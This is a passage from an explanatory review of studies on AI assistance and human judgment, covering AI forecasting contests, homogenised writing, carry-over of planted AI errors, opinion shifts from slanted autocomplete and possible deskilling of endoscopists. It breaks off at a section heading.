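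Metaculus holds regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems.

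Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these AI forecasters are specialised systems, and Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. It is less clear how well AI handles other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

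An AI that forecasts as well as a team of professionals is probably more accurate than the average of the members' forecasts in many ordinary workplace teams. Such a team could improve its combined forecast by copying the AI. But its members would then all be wrong whenever the AI was wrong, so their agreement would no longer be evidence that the forecast was sound.

They would also lose what people can add to an AI's forecast. In the headline experiment by Abels and Lenaerts, groups of eight of the strongest models were right 65.4% of the time when the researchers averaged their answers. Mixed groups of people and strong models were right 67.8% of the time, even though the average person alone was right only 55% of the time. The people answered without seeing the models' judgments, and they would probably have added less if they had consulted the models first.

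Adding forecasters doesn't help if they are weak or redundant. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, while a team of the ten best almost tied with the professionals.

Little direct evidence exists on how people forecast with current AI systems. The August 2026 survey cites the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues on teams of people and AI, as well as a preliminary pilot study that linked such a team's performance to its members' collaborative traits. The experiments behind the INSEAD correction recorded people's forecasts before and after they saw an AI's answer. Repeating this procedure with current models on hundreds of real forecasting questions would show whether people's errors move toward the AI's, and whether the crowd becomes less accurate when they do.

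## Do people who write with the same model come to write and think alike?

Texts that people write with the same model are usually more alike than texts they write alone. There is much less evidence that the writers come to think alike, and hardly any research has checked whether they repeat the model's mistakes. A short story, unlike a scan reading or a forecast, has no right answer for researchers to compare it with.

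Suppose three reporters use the same model to write about a council's plan to close a library. If all three articles use the same smooth, formal prose, they are alike in *style*. If all three mention the money saved and leave out the library's evening classes, they are alike in *content*. If the model's output includes the false claim that the council has already voted, and all three articles repeat it, they share an *error*. A shared style does readers little harm, but a shared omission can mislead them as badly as a false statement if the missing fact would have changed their view of the plan.

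### Turning texts into numbers

Most of this research relies on *embeddings*. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows. The usual score is the cosine of that angle:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first measuring how much a text is about food and the second how much it is about travel. Real embeddings often contain more than a thousand numbers, with no simple labels. The arrows from (0, 0) to texts at (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so the texts' similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

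These scores detect a shared topic well but can miss a contradiction. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two nearly identical sentences about research grants that still scored 0.98 after one was negated. In a long text, reversing a claim may barely change the score.

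Similarity scores also have to be compared with a baseline. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), people wrote eight-sentence stories without AI. The average similarity between two people's stories was already 0.83 when measured with a widely used OpenAI embedding model, so a score of 0.9 on that scale is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems.

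Counting shared words can miss similarities between texts because, as *Echoes in AI* (2025) points out, two texts can convey the same information with little overlap in wording. Comparing topics is too coarse to show that two stories have the same plot.

### Better stories that resemble one another

In the best-known early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, scoring those by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) than those by writers who worked alone. The writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained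 most.

The stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the average of the others in its group. Unaided stories scored about 90.0. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Wan and Kalman describe these as increases of 10.7% and 8.9%, but in the original paper those percentages are shares of the 8.1-point range that unaided stories covered. The scores themselves rose by 1% or less. These figures don't show whether a reader would notice the difference.

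The writers seem to have anchored on the model's ideas, since their stories were about 5% closer to those ideas than unaided stories were. The ideas were new to each writer and improved the individual stories, but the model gave everyone similar ideas, so the stories as a collection became less varied, even though no error was involved.

The effect can depend on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays. The writers worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it was used for, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike.

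The researchers also reduced every essay to a list of key points and grouped those that nearly repeated one another. By one standard, 94% of the points in unaided essays were distinct, compared with 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. The narrowing therefore affected content as well as style. But it came mainly from the passages that InstructGPT wrote, and the text people typed themselves was no less varied. People accepted similar suggestions, but the experiment found no evidence that they had begun to think alike.

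Companies now routinely train their assistants on human feedback, so InstructGPT is the better guide to current tools. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one extreme result. The gap in diversity between human and model writing is still large. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), stories that people wrote and revised in turn scored 0.53 for diversity, compared with 0.19 for stories that AI wrote and revised. The human stories received lower ratings for creativity, however.

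### Whose style do writers move toward?

A similarity score doesn't show who moved toward whom. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha investigated this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), which they presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and randomly chose who would see autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

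The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 when both groups had them. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared each country's AI-assisted texts with the other country's unaided ones. Suggestions moved the Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and moved the American texts 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Indian participants took 53% of their text from the suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans.

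A classifier correctly identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time without AI suggestions and 83.5% of the time with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely above the 55% it would have scored by always choosing India. The emails didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, so the drop probably came from a change in style.

Writing with AI also changed the content of essays. One Indian participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, whereas an essay written with AI focused on lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Essays on biryani written with AI left out regional recipes and side dishes and used phrases such as "rich flavors and spices". These essays contain no obvious falsehoods, but they leave out the details an outsider would learn most from. The researchers chose examples to illustrate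 these losses, so it is hard to say how common the losses were.

The evidence that the suggestions changed people's stated preferences was weaker. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and three of the 36 Indian participants with AI chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it. If the suggestions had no effect, all three would still be in the AI group about one time in five. Anyone who named sushi because the model suggested it would have made a real error by misstating their own tastes.

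### Do a model's edits preserve the writer's meaning?

The findings of two recent papers seem to conflict on this question. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts. In one part of the research, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase texts that people had written before ChatGPT. They scored each text's complexity using features such as vocabulary range and sentence structure. The scores generally varied less after rewriting, by 21% to 50% in the significant results they highlight, but varied more in one of the 12 main comparisons.

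The rewrites appeared to preserve meaning, since 87% had a similarity above 0.95 to the original. But they removed clues about the writers. Software that inferred traits such as age and personality from a text was about six percentage points less accurate on the rewrites, and it misclassified Republican politicians as Democrats more often.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who had the model write a large part of their essay than among people without access.

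This doesn't show that the model changed anyone's argument, because people chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would have avoided this problem.

The team's editing experiment is more convincing. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after an expert's comments. The researchers asked three newer models to revise the same first drafts. In the embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. In one essay, Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed "the perks do not outweigh the persistent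 cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's point.

The two teams gave models different work and judged the results by different standards.

| | Sourati and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Mostly stories, abstracts, posts and personal essays | Argumentative essays |
| The model's task | Polish or rephrase a finished text | Revise a draft, or help to write an essay |
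| Models | GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Gemini Pro | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku |
| Test of meaning | Is the rewrite close to the original? | Does it move further than a person's own revision, and in which direction? |

An edit can weaken or reverse the conclusion of an argument, but a story about someone tied to a chair has no such conclusion. The way meaning was tested probably matters as much as this difference. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. In Wan and Kalman's experiment, unaided stories by different people were typically 34 degrees apart when measured with the same embedding model. A rewrite that barely passed 0.95 would therefore have moved about half as far from its original as one person's story is from another's. If a thousand rewrites all move a little in the same direction, the whole collection shifts, even though each rewrite can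 look faithful to its original.

A high similarity score can't rule out a reversed conclusion either, because embeddings register negation poorly. Sourati and colleagues did check some meanings themselves, with four of them rating 20 pairs of Reddit texts at an average similarity of 2.97 out of 3. That result is reassuring for stories, but it is weak evidence about arguments.

The evidence from Abdulhai and colleagues has the opposite weakness. Embeddings reflect style as well as content, and the models changed the style by cutting pronouns by 40% to 60% and adding many adjectives. Those changes alone might move the embeddings of 86 essays in one direction without altering any arguments. The reversed sentence shows that such edits can change a claim, but nobody knows how often they do. Readers could measure this by counting the conclusions that changed, without knowing who had edited each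 essay.

Some of the best evidence about content comes from peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose one review that detection software classed as human and one that it classed as AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores on average (4.43 compared with 4.13), though the abstract reports a difference of a full point. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the results.

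Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the gap, though reviewers who delegate their work may also have different priorities. If all of a paper's reviewers used a model, they might all fail to mention that the paper was unclear, and an editor could easily mistake their silence for agreement that the writing was fine.

### What word counts before and after ChatGPT can establish

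Sourati and colleagues looked for the influence of models outside experiments by tracking Reddit stories, local news and the abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onward. The complexity of the writing became less varied in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Variation in the abstracts was already falling before the release, but it fell faster afterward.

Increases in AI-written text also helped predict later falls in variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, though not in the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the researchers used 20 months of past values to predict a series only 83 months long, which makes it easy to find patterns that are due to chance.

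*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in more than a million hours of recorded speech after ChatGPT's release. Few other changes in late 2022 would have made people say these particular words more often. Because the study focused on spontaneous speech, the speakers are also less likely to have been reading scripts drafted by a model.

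The counts can't show how the words reached each speaker. Suppose a lecturer picks up "delve" from ChatGPT and 200 of her students pick it up from her. A word count registers 201 people who talk more like the model, although only she has used it. Zhivar Sourati told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that people who don't use models may still feel pressure to match those who do. His colleague Morteza Dehghani said much the same in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*.

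If they are right, word counts may be a fair measure of a model's total influence on a language but a poor measure of how using the model changes a person. Separating the two would require following individuals whose use of AI is known, or randomly assigning people to use it. Even then, someone may pick up words like "delve" from ChatGPT without adopting its opinions. Experiments in which writing assistants shift users' opinions, covered in the next section, test more directly whether people come to think alike.

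### New moves in Go

Learning from a machine can also make people more inventive. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a similar free program followed in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of human players' moves, which had been fairly stable, then improved by about two percentage points in less than two years. Players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that players also made more novel moves, and that this novelty was associated with better decisions.

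Go players can make moves that are new to the game's history and still become more alike, if they all learn those moves from the same program. Something like this may have happened, since *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor.

However, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings has declined recently, but over the same period many small groups of players have given way to a few large ones, so players may be copying one another as much as the software.

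Any convergence in Go has mostly been toward better play. Go players can also test what they learn, because a bad move tends to lose games, while a writer who accepts a bad suggestion may never find out that it was bad.

### Varied prompts can keep stories diverse

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment became alike because everyone's ideas came from the same few prompts. When they reused one of those prompts, GPT-4's plots had an average similarity of 91.0 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the voices of ten invented characters, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots in different characters' voices had an average similarity of 82.9.

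People who could draw on these varied plots wrote stories that were no more alike than unaided ones. Similarity to the group average was 0.49 points lower with one plot and 0.36 points lower with up to five, whereas Doshi and Hauser found increases. With only 97 stories, these small decreases could be due to chance, but the margin of error is narrow enough that increases as large as Doshi and Hauser's are unlikely. The experiment had no group that received uniform ideas, so the newer model or other differences between the experiments may also have helped keep the stories from becoming more alike.

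Leaving more of the planning to people may work too. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories did not become significantly more similar in genre when people stayed involved in finding ideas and outlining. But genre is a coarse measure, since two detective stories can have the same plot or entirely different ones. Switching to another company's model looks less promising, because the three models that revised the essays on self-driving cars came from different companies and all moved the essays in the same direction.

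Varying the prompts makes ideas less repetitive, but it would probably do little about shared errors, because ten characters played by one model all draw on the same knowledge. If the model has the wrong date for a treaty, the characters will get it wrong too.

### How much of this likeness is error?

Similar style is weak evidence that people share a model's errors. Two doctors can have the same model polish their notes and still reach different diagnoses. Similar claims and omissions are stronger evidence, because a writer who takes her points from a model also takes the wrong ones and omits what the model omitted. But the clearest error in these experiments, a single reversed sentence about self-driving cars, came from a model editing alone, with no writer to accept or reject the change.

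A direct test would have people write about facts with help from a model whose mistakes and omissions the researchers know in advance. For example, the model could draft a leaflet about a medicine and leave out its most dangerous side effect. If 80% of people writing from their own notes mentioned the side effect, but only 30% of those editing the model's draft did, the catch rate would be 50 points below the unaided baseline. The missing sentence might still have little effect on the leaflets' similarity as measured with an embedding model. Editors might well overlook the omission, much as students in the flight simulator missed events the aid did not announce.

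## Do a model's errors stay with people after the model is gone?

They can, at least for a few minutes. In several experiments, people who had worked with an AI that kept making the same mistake went on making it without the AI. None of these experiments tested people again days later. People also picked up good judgment from accurate systems, which suggests that the errors persist partly through ordinary learning from a source people had reason to trust.

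To isolate carry-over, researchers have to rule out two other effects. A recruiter may be following a biased AI's ranking while it is on her screen, and people may do worse in general after losing an AI's help, as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found. Researchers therefore plant an error in the AI's advice. One group works with that AI while another works alone, and then both groups work alone. They count how often each group makes that error in the final stage.

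### An invented disease

This design comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), which used a made-up disease so that nobody would have prior knowledge of it. Participants looked at images of "tissue samples", each made of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the colours were reversed. The researchers kept only people who could apply their rule in a practice round.

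A simulated AI put the label "positive" or "negative" above each sample. It was right on 50 of 60 samples but wrong on all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. This result shows only that people follow a biased AI while they can see its labels.

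The second experiment added a stage without the AI. While 100 online participants had the AI's advice, they got 35% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 6% for 99 people working alone. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The people who had used it still got 18% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 5% for the others.

In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others alone. Those who started with it misclassified 37% of the critical samples with its help and 33% afterwards without it. Those who started alone misclassified only 7%, then 37% once the AI began to advise them. Vicente and Matute had expected starting alone to protect people from the AI's errors, but it didn't.

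The same researchers repeated the test with 243 people in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). This time the AI was wrong about samples with 60% dark cells, and one group never used the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the critical samples in the three experiments that tested them afterwards. The 2026 figures for AI users include only those who were not warned about AI errors.

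| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, 243 people | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |

Between 45% and 87% of the AI's effect remained after it was gone, compared with people who had not used it. These are averages, and individuals differed widely. In the first of the three experiments, people's scores after the AI was gone varied almost twice as much as they would have if everyone had had the same 18% chance of misclassifying each critical sample. A minority probably adopted the mistake almost completely, while most people dropped it or never picked it up.

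### What people seem to have learned

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for why the errors continued without the AI. People may have been slow to start examining the samples properly again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a wrong rule from it. If they had only been slow, they would have made fewer errors as they went on, but in the 197-person experiment the number of errors stayed high to the end.

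The wrong rule may have been simply a shifted boundary. The correct boundary between negative and positive is 50% dark cells. Someone who sees the AI call samples with 40% dark cells positive and samples with 30% negative might move her boundary to about 35%. She would then misclassify the 40% samples as positive. She would also tend to call 50% samples positive, and would occasionally misclassify the 30% samples, which are now close to her boundary. But she should get slightly better at the 60% samples, which are now further from it.

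The results of the 197-person experiment fit this account. Of the five evenly split samples, which have no correct answer, people who had used the AI classified an average of 3.7 in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet. People who had used the AI also misclassified more of the 30% samples (5% versus 0%) and fewer of the 60% samples (1% versus 4%). These last two differences are small, but the 2026 experiment, in which the AI erred on the other side of the boundary, shows the same pattern in the opposite direction.

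A moved boundary would also explain a mixed result among medical students. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave 86 of them the tissue task and again found that the planted error persisted. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that the students who had used the AI were also slightly more accurate afterwards on the kind of case it had got right. In discussing a related experiment, they warn that higher accuracy may come from a shifted criterion rather than a better ability to tell cases apart.

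### How a small human bias can grow

The error in the tissue task came from the researchers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an AI that learned its bias from human answers and passed it to other people in a stronger form. The paper's experiments included 1,401 people in all.

Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new sets, it classified 65% of them as more sad.

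The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were unreliable as well as biased, with only 63% of them correct. When an image gives little clue to how people will label it, a network can improve its guesses by favouring the more common label, just as someone betting on a coin that lands heads 53% of the time should always bet on heads. The researchers tested this explanation by training the network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", and it answered "sad" for every set. When they used correct labels and changed just enough of them to make 53% "sad", the bias stayed at 3 points. More accurate labels would therefore have prevented the amplification, even with the same slight bias.

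Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets alongside the network that had learned from human answers. For each set, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers were mainly interested in the first answer, which people gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. Before working with the network, people answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they gave "sad" as their first answer 56.3% of the time overall and 61.4% in the last 50 sets, about three quarters of the way to the network's own rate.

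Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or were misled about the source of the answers. The table shows how many percentage points each group's rate of "sad" answers rose above its starting level.

| Source of the answers | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Other people | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The 0.9-point rise could be due to chance. The network's answers influenced people more than human answers did, partly because the network's were more biased and more consistent. The label also mattered, since the same answers had less effect when people thought another person had given them.

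Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, although their experiment tested only one cycle. They did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. People working alone also tended to become less biased with practice. The original 50 participants answered "sad" 57% of the time in their first block of sets and 52% after that.

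### Accurate systems pass on good judgment

Another of their experiments shows that people can learn from a system's strengths in the same way. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with three algorithms in varying order and always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. With an algorithm that was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With one that was about 25 points too high on average, their estimates rose by 2 points. Among 50 other people who used only the biased algorithm, estimates rose by 5 points.

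The third algorithm made errors as large as the biased one's, but in both directions, and it did not bias people's estimates. This suggests that people absorb errors that follow a pattern, not errors that are merely frequent, which matters for judging the risk from real systems.

People reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one, although by the researchers' measures both had changed their estimates equally.

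In both the face and dot tasks, people kept seeing the AI's answers between their own judgments. These experiments therefore show that a bias can enter a person's independent judgment, but not that it lasts after the AI is gone. Glickman and Sharot came closer to testing whether it lasts with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. They had people choose which of six individuals was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing a series of these pictures. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%. People made the second round of choices straight after seeing the pictures, so this result is also short-term.

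### Writing assistants that take sides

Experiments on opinions show people moving toward a model's slant rather than its errors, because an opinion cannot be wrong in the way a diagnosis can. They are still informative because they used language models in a familiar task, writing, and questioned people after they had finished.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 59th percentile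 of the group without help. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by 0.19 standard deviations.

Few people recognised that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. The share was 30% among those who probably disagreed with the assistant and 10% among those who probably agreed with it. The researchers had to estimate who agreed because they asked about people's earlier views only at the end, after the assistant had affected the answers.

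*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), since published in *Science Advances*, extended the work to 2,582 people in two experiments. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that people moved about half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its text. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed.

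It is unclear why the suggestions change people's opinions. One theory, given in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, is that people talk themselves into a view by writing it down. This fits the finding that suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, but it can't explain why people who used none of the suggested text also shifted. Jakesch and colleagues propose that a suggestion appearing mid-sentence interrupts the writer's own thinking and makes her consider the model's point, whether or not she accepts the suggestion. This might explain the shift in people who used none of the text.

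### Do warnings help?

Researchers told some writers about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

In the tissue task, warnings seem to have helped a little. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments, and the table shows how often people misclassified the critical samples.

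| Message before the task | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |
| General warning that AI can err (second experiment) | 17% | 14% |
| No warning (second experiment) | 30% | 28% |
| General warning that AI can err (third experiment) | 32% | 15% |
| No warning (third experiment) | 35% | 24% |

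The top three rows come from the first experiment. Its two accuracy figures describe the same AI, but only the figure that stressed errors made people clearly more careful while they used the AI.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was gone. They base this on the finding that the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But a direct comparison of the warned and unwarned groups shows a difference, 15% against 24%, that could be due to chance. A stronger argument for their conclusion is that warned people made fewer of these errors afterwards than unwarned people in all three experiments.

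Warnings may work better for tissue samples than for opinions because a warned person can look at the sample again and judge it for herself. Forewarning may have helped against false directives in the flight simulator for the same reason. A writer who learns that her assistant is biased about the death penalty has nothing similar to check her opinion against.

### From minutes to months

Vicente and Matute (2023) write that AI bias can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments don't show that. The whole session in their 243-person replication took about 13 minutes on average. Jakesch and colleagues ran their opinion survey as part of a session that lasted about six minutes.

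Some evidence suggests that what people learn from an AI can last for months. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised conversation with an AI corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, those people still held fewer misconceptions than a comparison group. But the AI in that experiment was right and was used specifically to argue against a false belief. An error that someone picks up without noticing may fade faster, especially if everyday work keeps contradicting it.

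People may also never see evidence that contradicts the error. A radiologist who has learned to ignore one part of the image may not hear about the cancers she misses there until years later, if at all. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions about a kidney condition in children. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out what the AI was relying on. This case is closer to real practice than a task with coloured cells, but a single case can't rule out other reasons for the change.

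Most participants in the experiments were novices at tasks they had just learned. Even the medical students had no relevant expertise, since the disease did not exist. Experienced professionals can compare an AI's advice with years of their own cases, so they may absorb less of it. Vicente and Matute also took part in all the replications of the tissue experiment, which used nearly the same materials. Glickman and Sharot's results independently support the general idea, but not the findings on how long the effect lasts.

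The simulated AI was also unusually consistent. It failed on every sample of one kind and on almost nothing else, which made its error easy to learn. A deployed system might miss 30% of one type of tumour and 10% of another, and its users would find that pattern much harder to learn. But they might work with it for years instead of minutes.

### If people learned a rule, they need the right answers

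Glickman and Sharot argue that if people see an AI as better than themselves at a task, "learning its bias can be considered perfectly rational". Much of the evidence fits this view. People learned more from answers they thought came from an AI, they improved when the AI was accurate, and they ignored errors that had no pattern.

The tissue experiments are harder to explain as sensible learning. Participants knew the correct rule and could apply it about 95% of the time to the samples on which the AI was always wrong. The AI was right on only 83% of samples overall, so most participants would have done better to rely on their own judgment. But they had no good way to know this. The medical students, for example, never learned whether any of their answers were right, and an AI that is right about nearly everything else can reasonably make someone doubt her own perception. The writing experiments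 are even harder to explain this way, because most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them.

What an employer should do depends on why people repeat an AI's errors. If they are careless, telling them to concentrate may be enough. If they have learned a false rule, they can concentrate hard and still repeat the errors, so they need to see correct answers for the kind of case that the AI gets wrong. Naming the error should also help, such as telling people that the tool mislabels samples with 40% dark cells. In the warnings they tested, Vicente and Matute told people only that the AI could be wrong, or how often, but not which cases it got wrong.

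Correcting the software may not be enough either. If a hospital fixes the AI from the earlier example that missed tumours near the chest wall, its radiologists may still neglect that area. Working with the corrected version might gradually undo the habit, just as the accurate algorithm improved people's estimates of the dots, but nobody has tested this. And if the hospital trains its next model on those radiologists' unaided readings, the new model could learn the old error.

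## Do people lose the skill to judge without AI?

Beginners who practise with an AI that hands them answers tend to do worse without it than beginners who practised alone. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already had is much weaker. The best-known study found a drop in performance among Polish doctors, but their patients and workload changed at the same time, and two later studies in other countries found no drop.

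Suppose a hospital has software that marks growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. One day the software is down, and three doctors each miss a flat growth that it would have marked. Anna used to recognise such growths but has forgotten what they look like. Ben trained with the software and never learned to recognise them. Clara still can, but she is used to waiting for the mark and moves the camera too quickly. All three misses look the same to the hospital, but only Anna has lost a skill.

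Each explanation needs a different kind of study. To find people like Anna, researchers have to test experienced doctors before the software arrives and again after long use, and compare them with doctors who never had it. To find people like Ben, they can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the software, then test everyone unaided. Clara's problem is effort, so her results should recover once she has a strong reason to try or knows the software is gone for good.

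### Fewer growths found at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. After the introduction, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some procedures without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

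The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before they started using AI, the doctors found one in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, in procedures without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is probably not due to chance. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

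The rate was 25.3% in procedures with AI. The software therefore seems to add about three points compared with unaided procedures in the same months, and nothing compared with the months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of such software for this reason. If doctors in a trial's control group use AI in their other work, their unaided results may already have declined.

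The drop did not extend to the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 unaided procedures in both periods, and six cancers before they started using AI and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline.

### What else changed that winter

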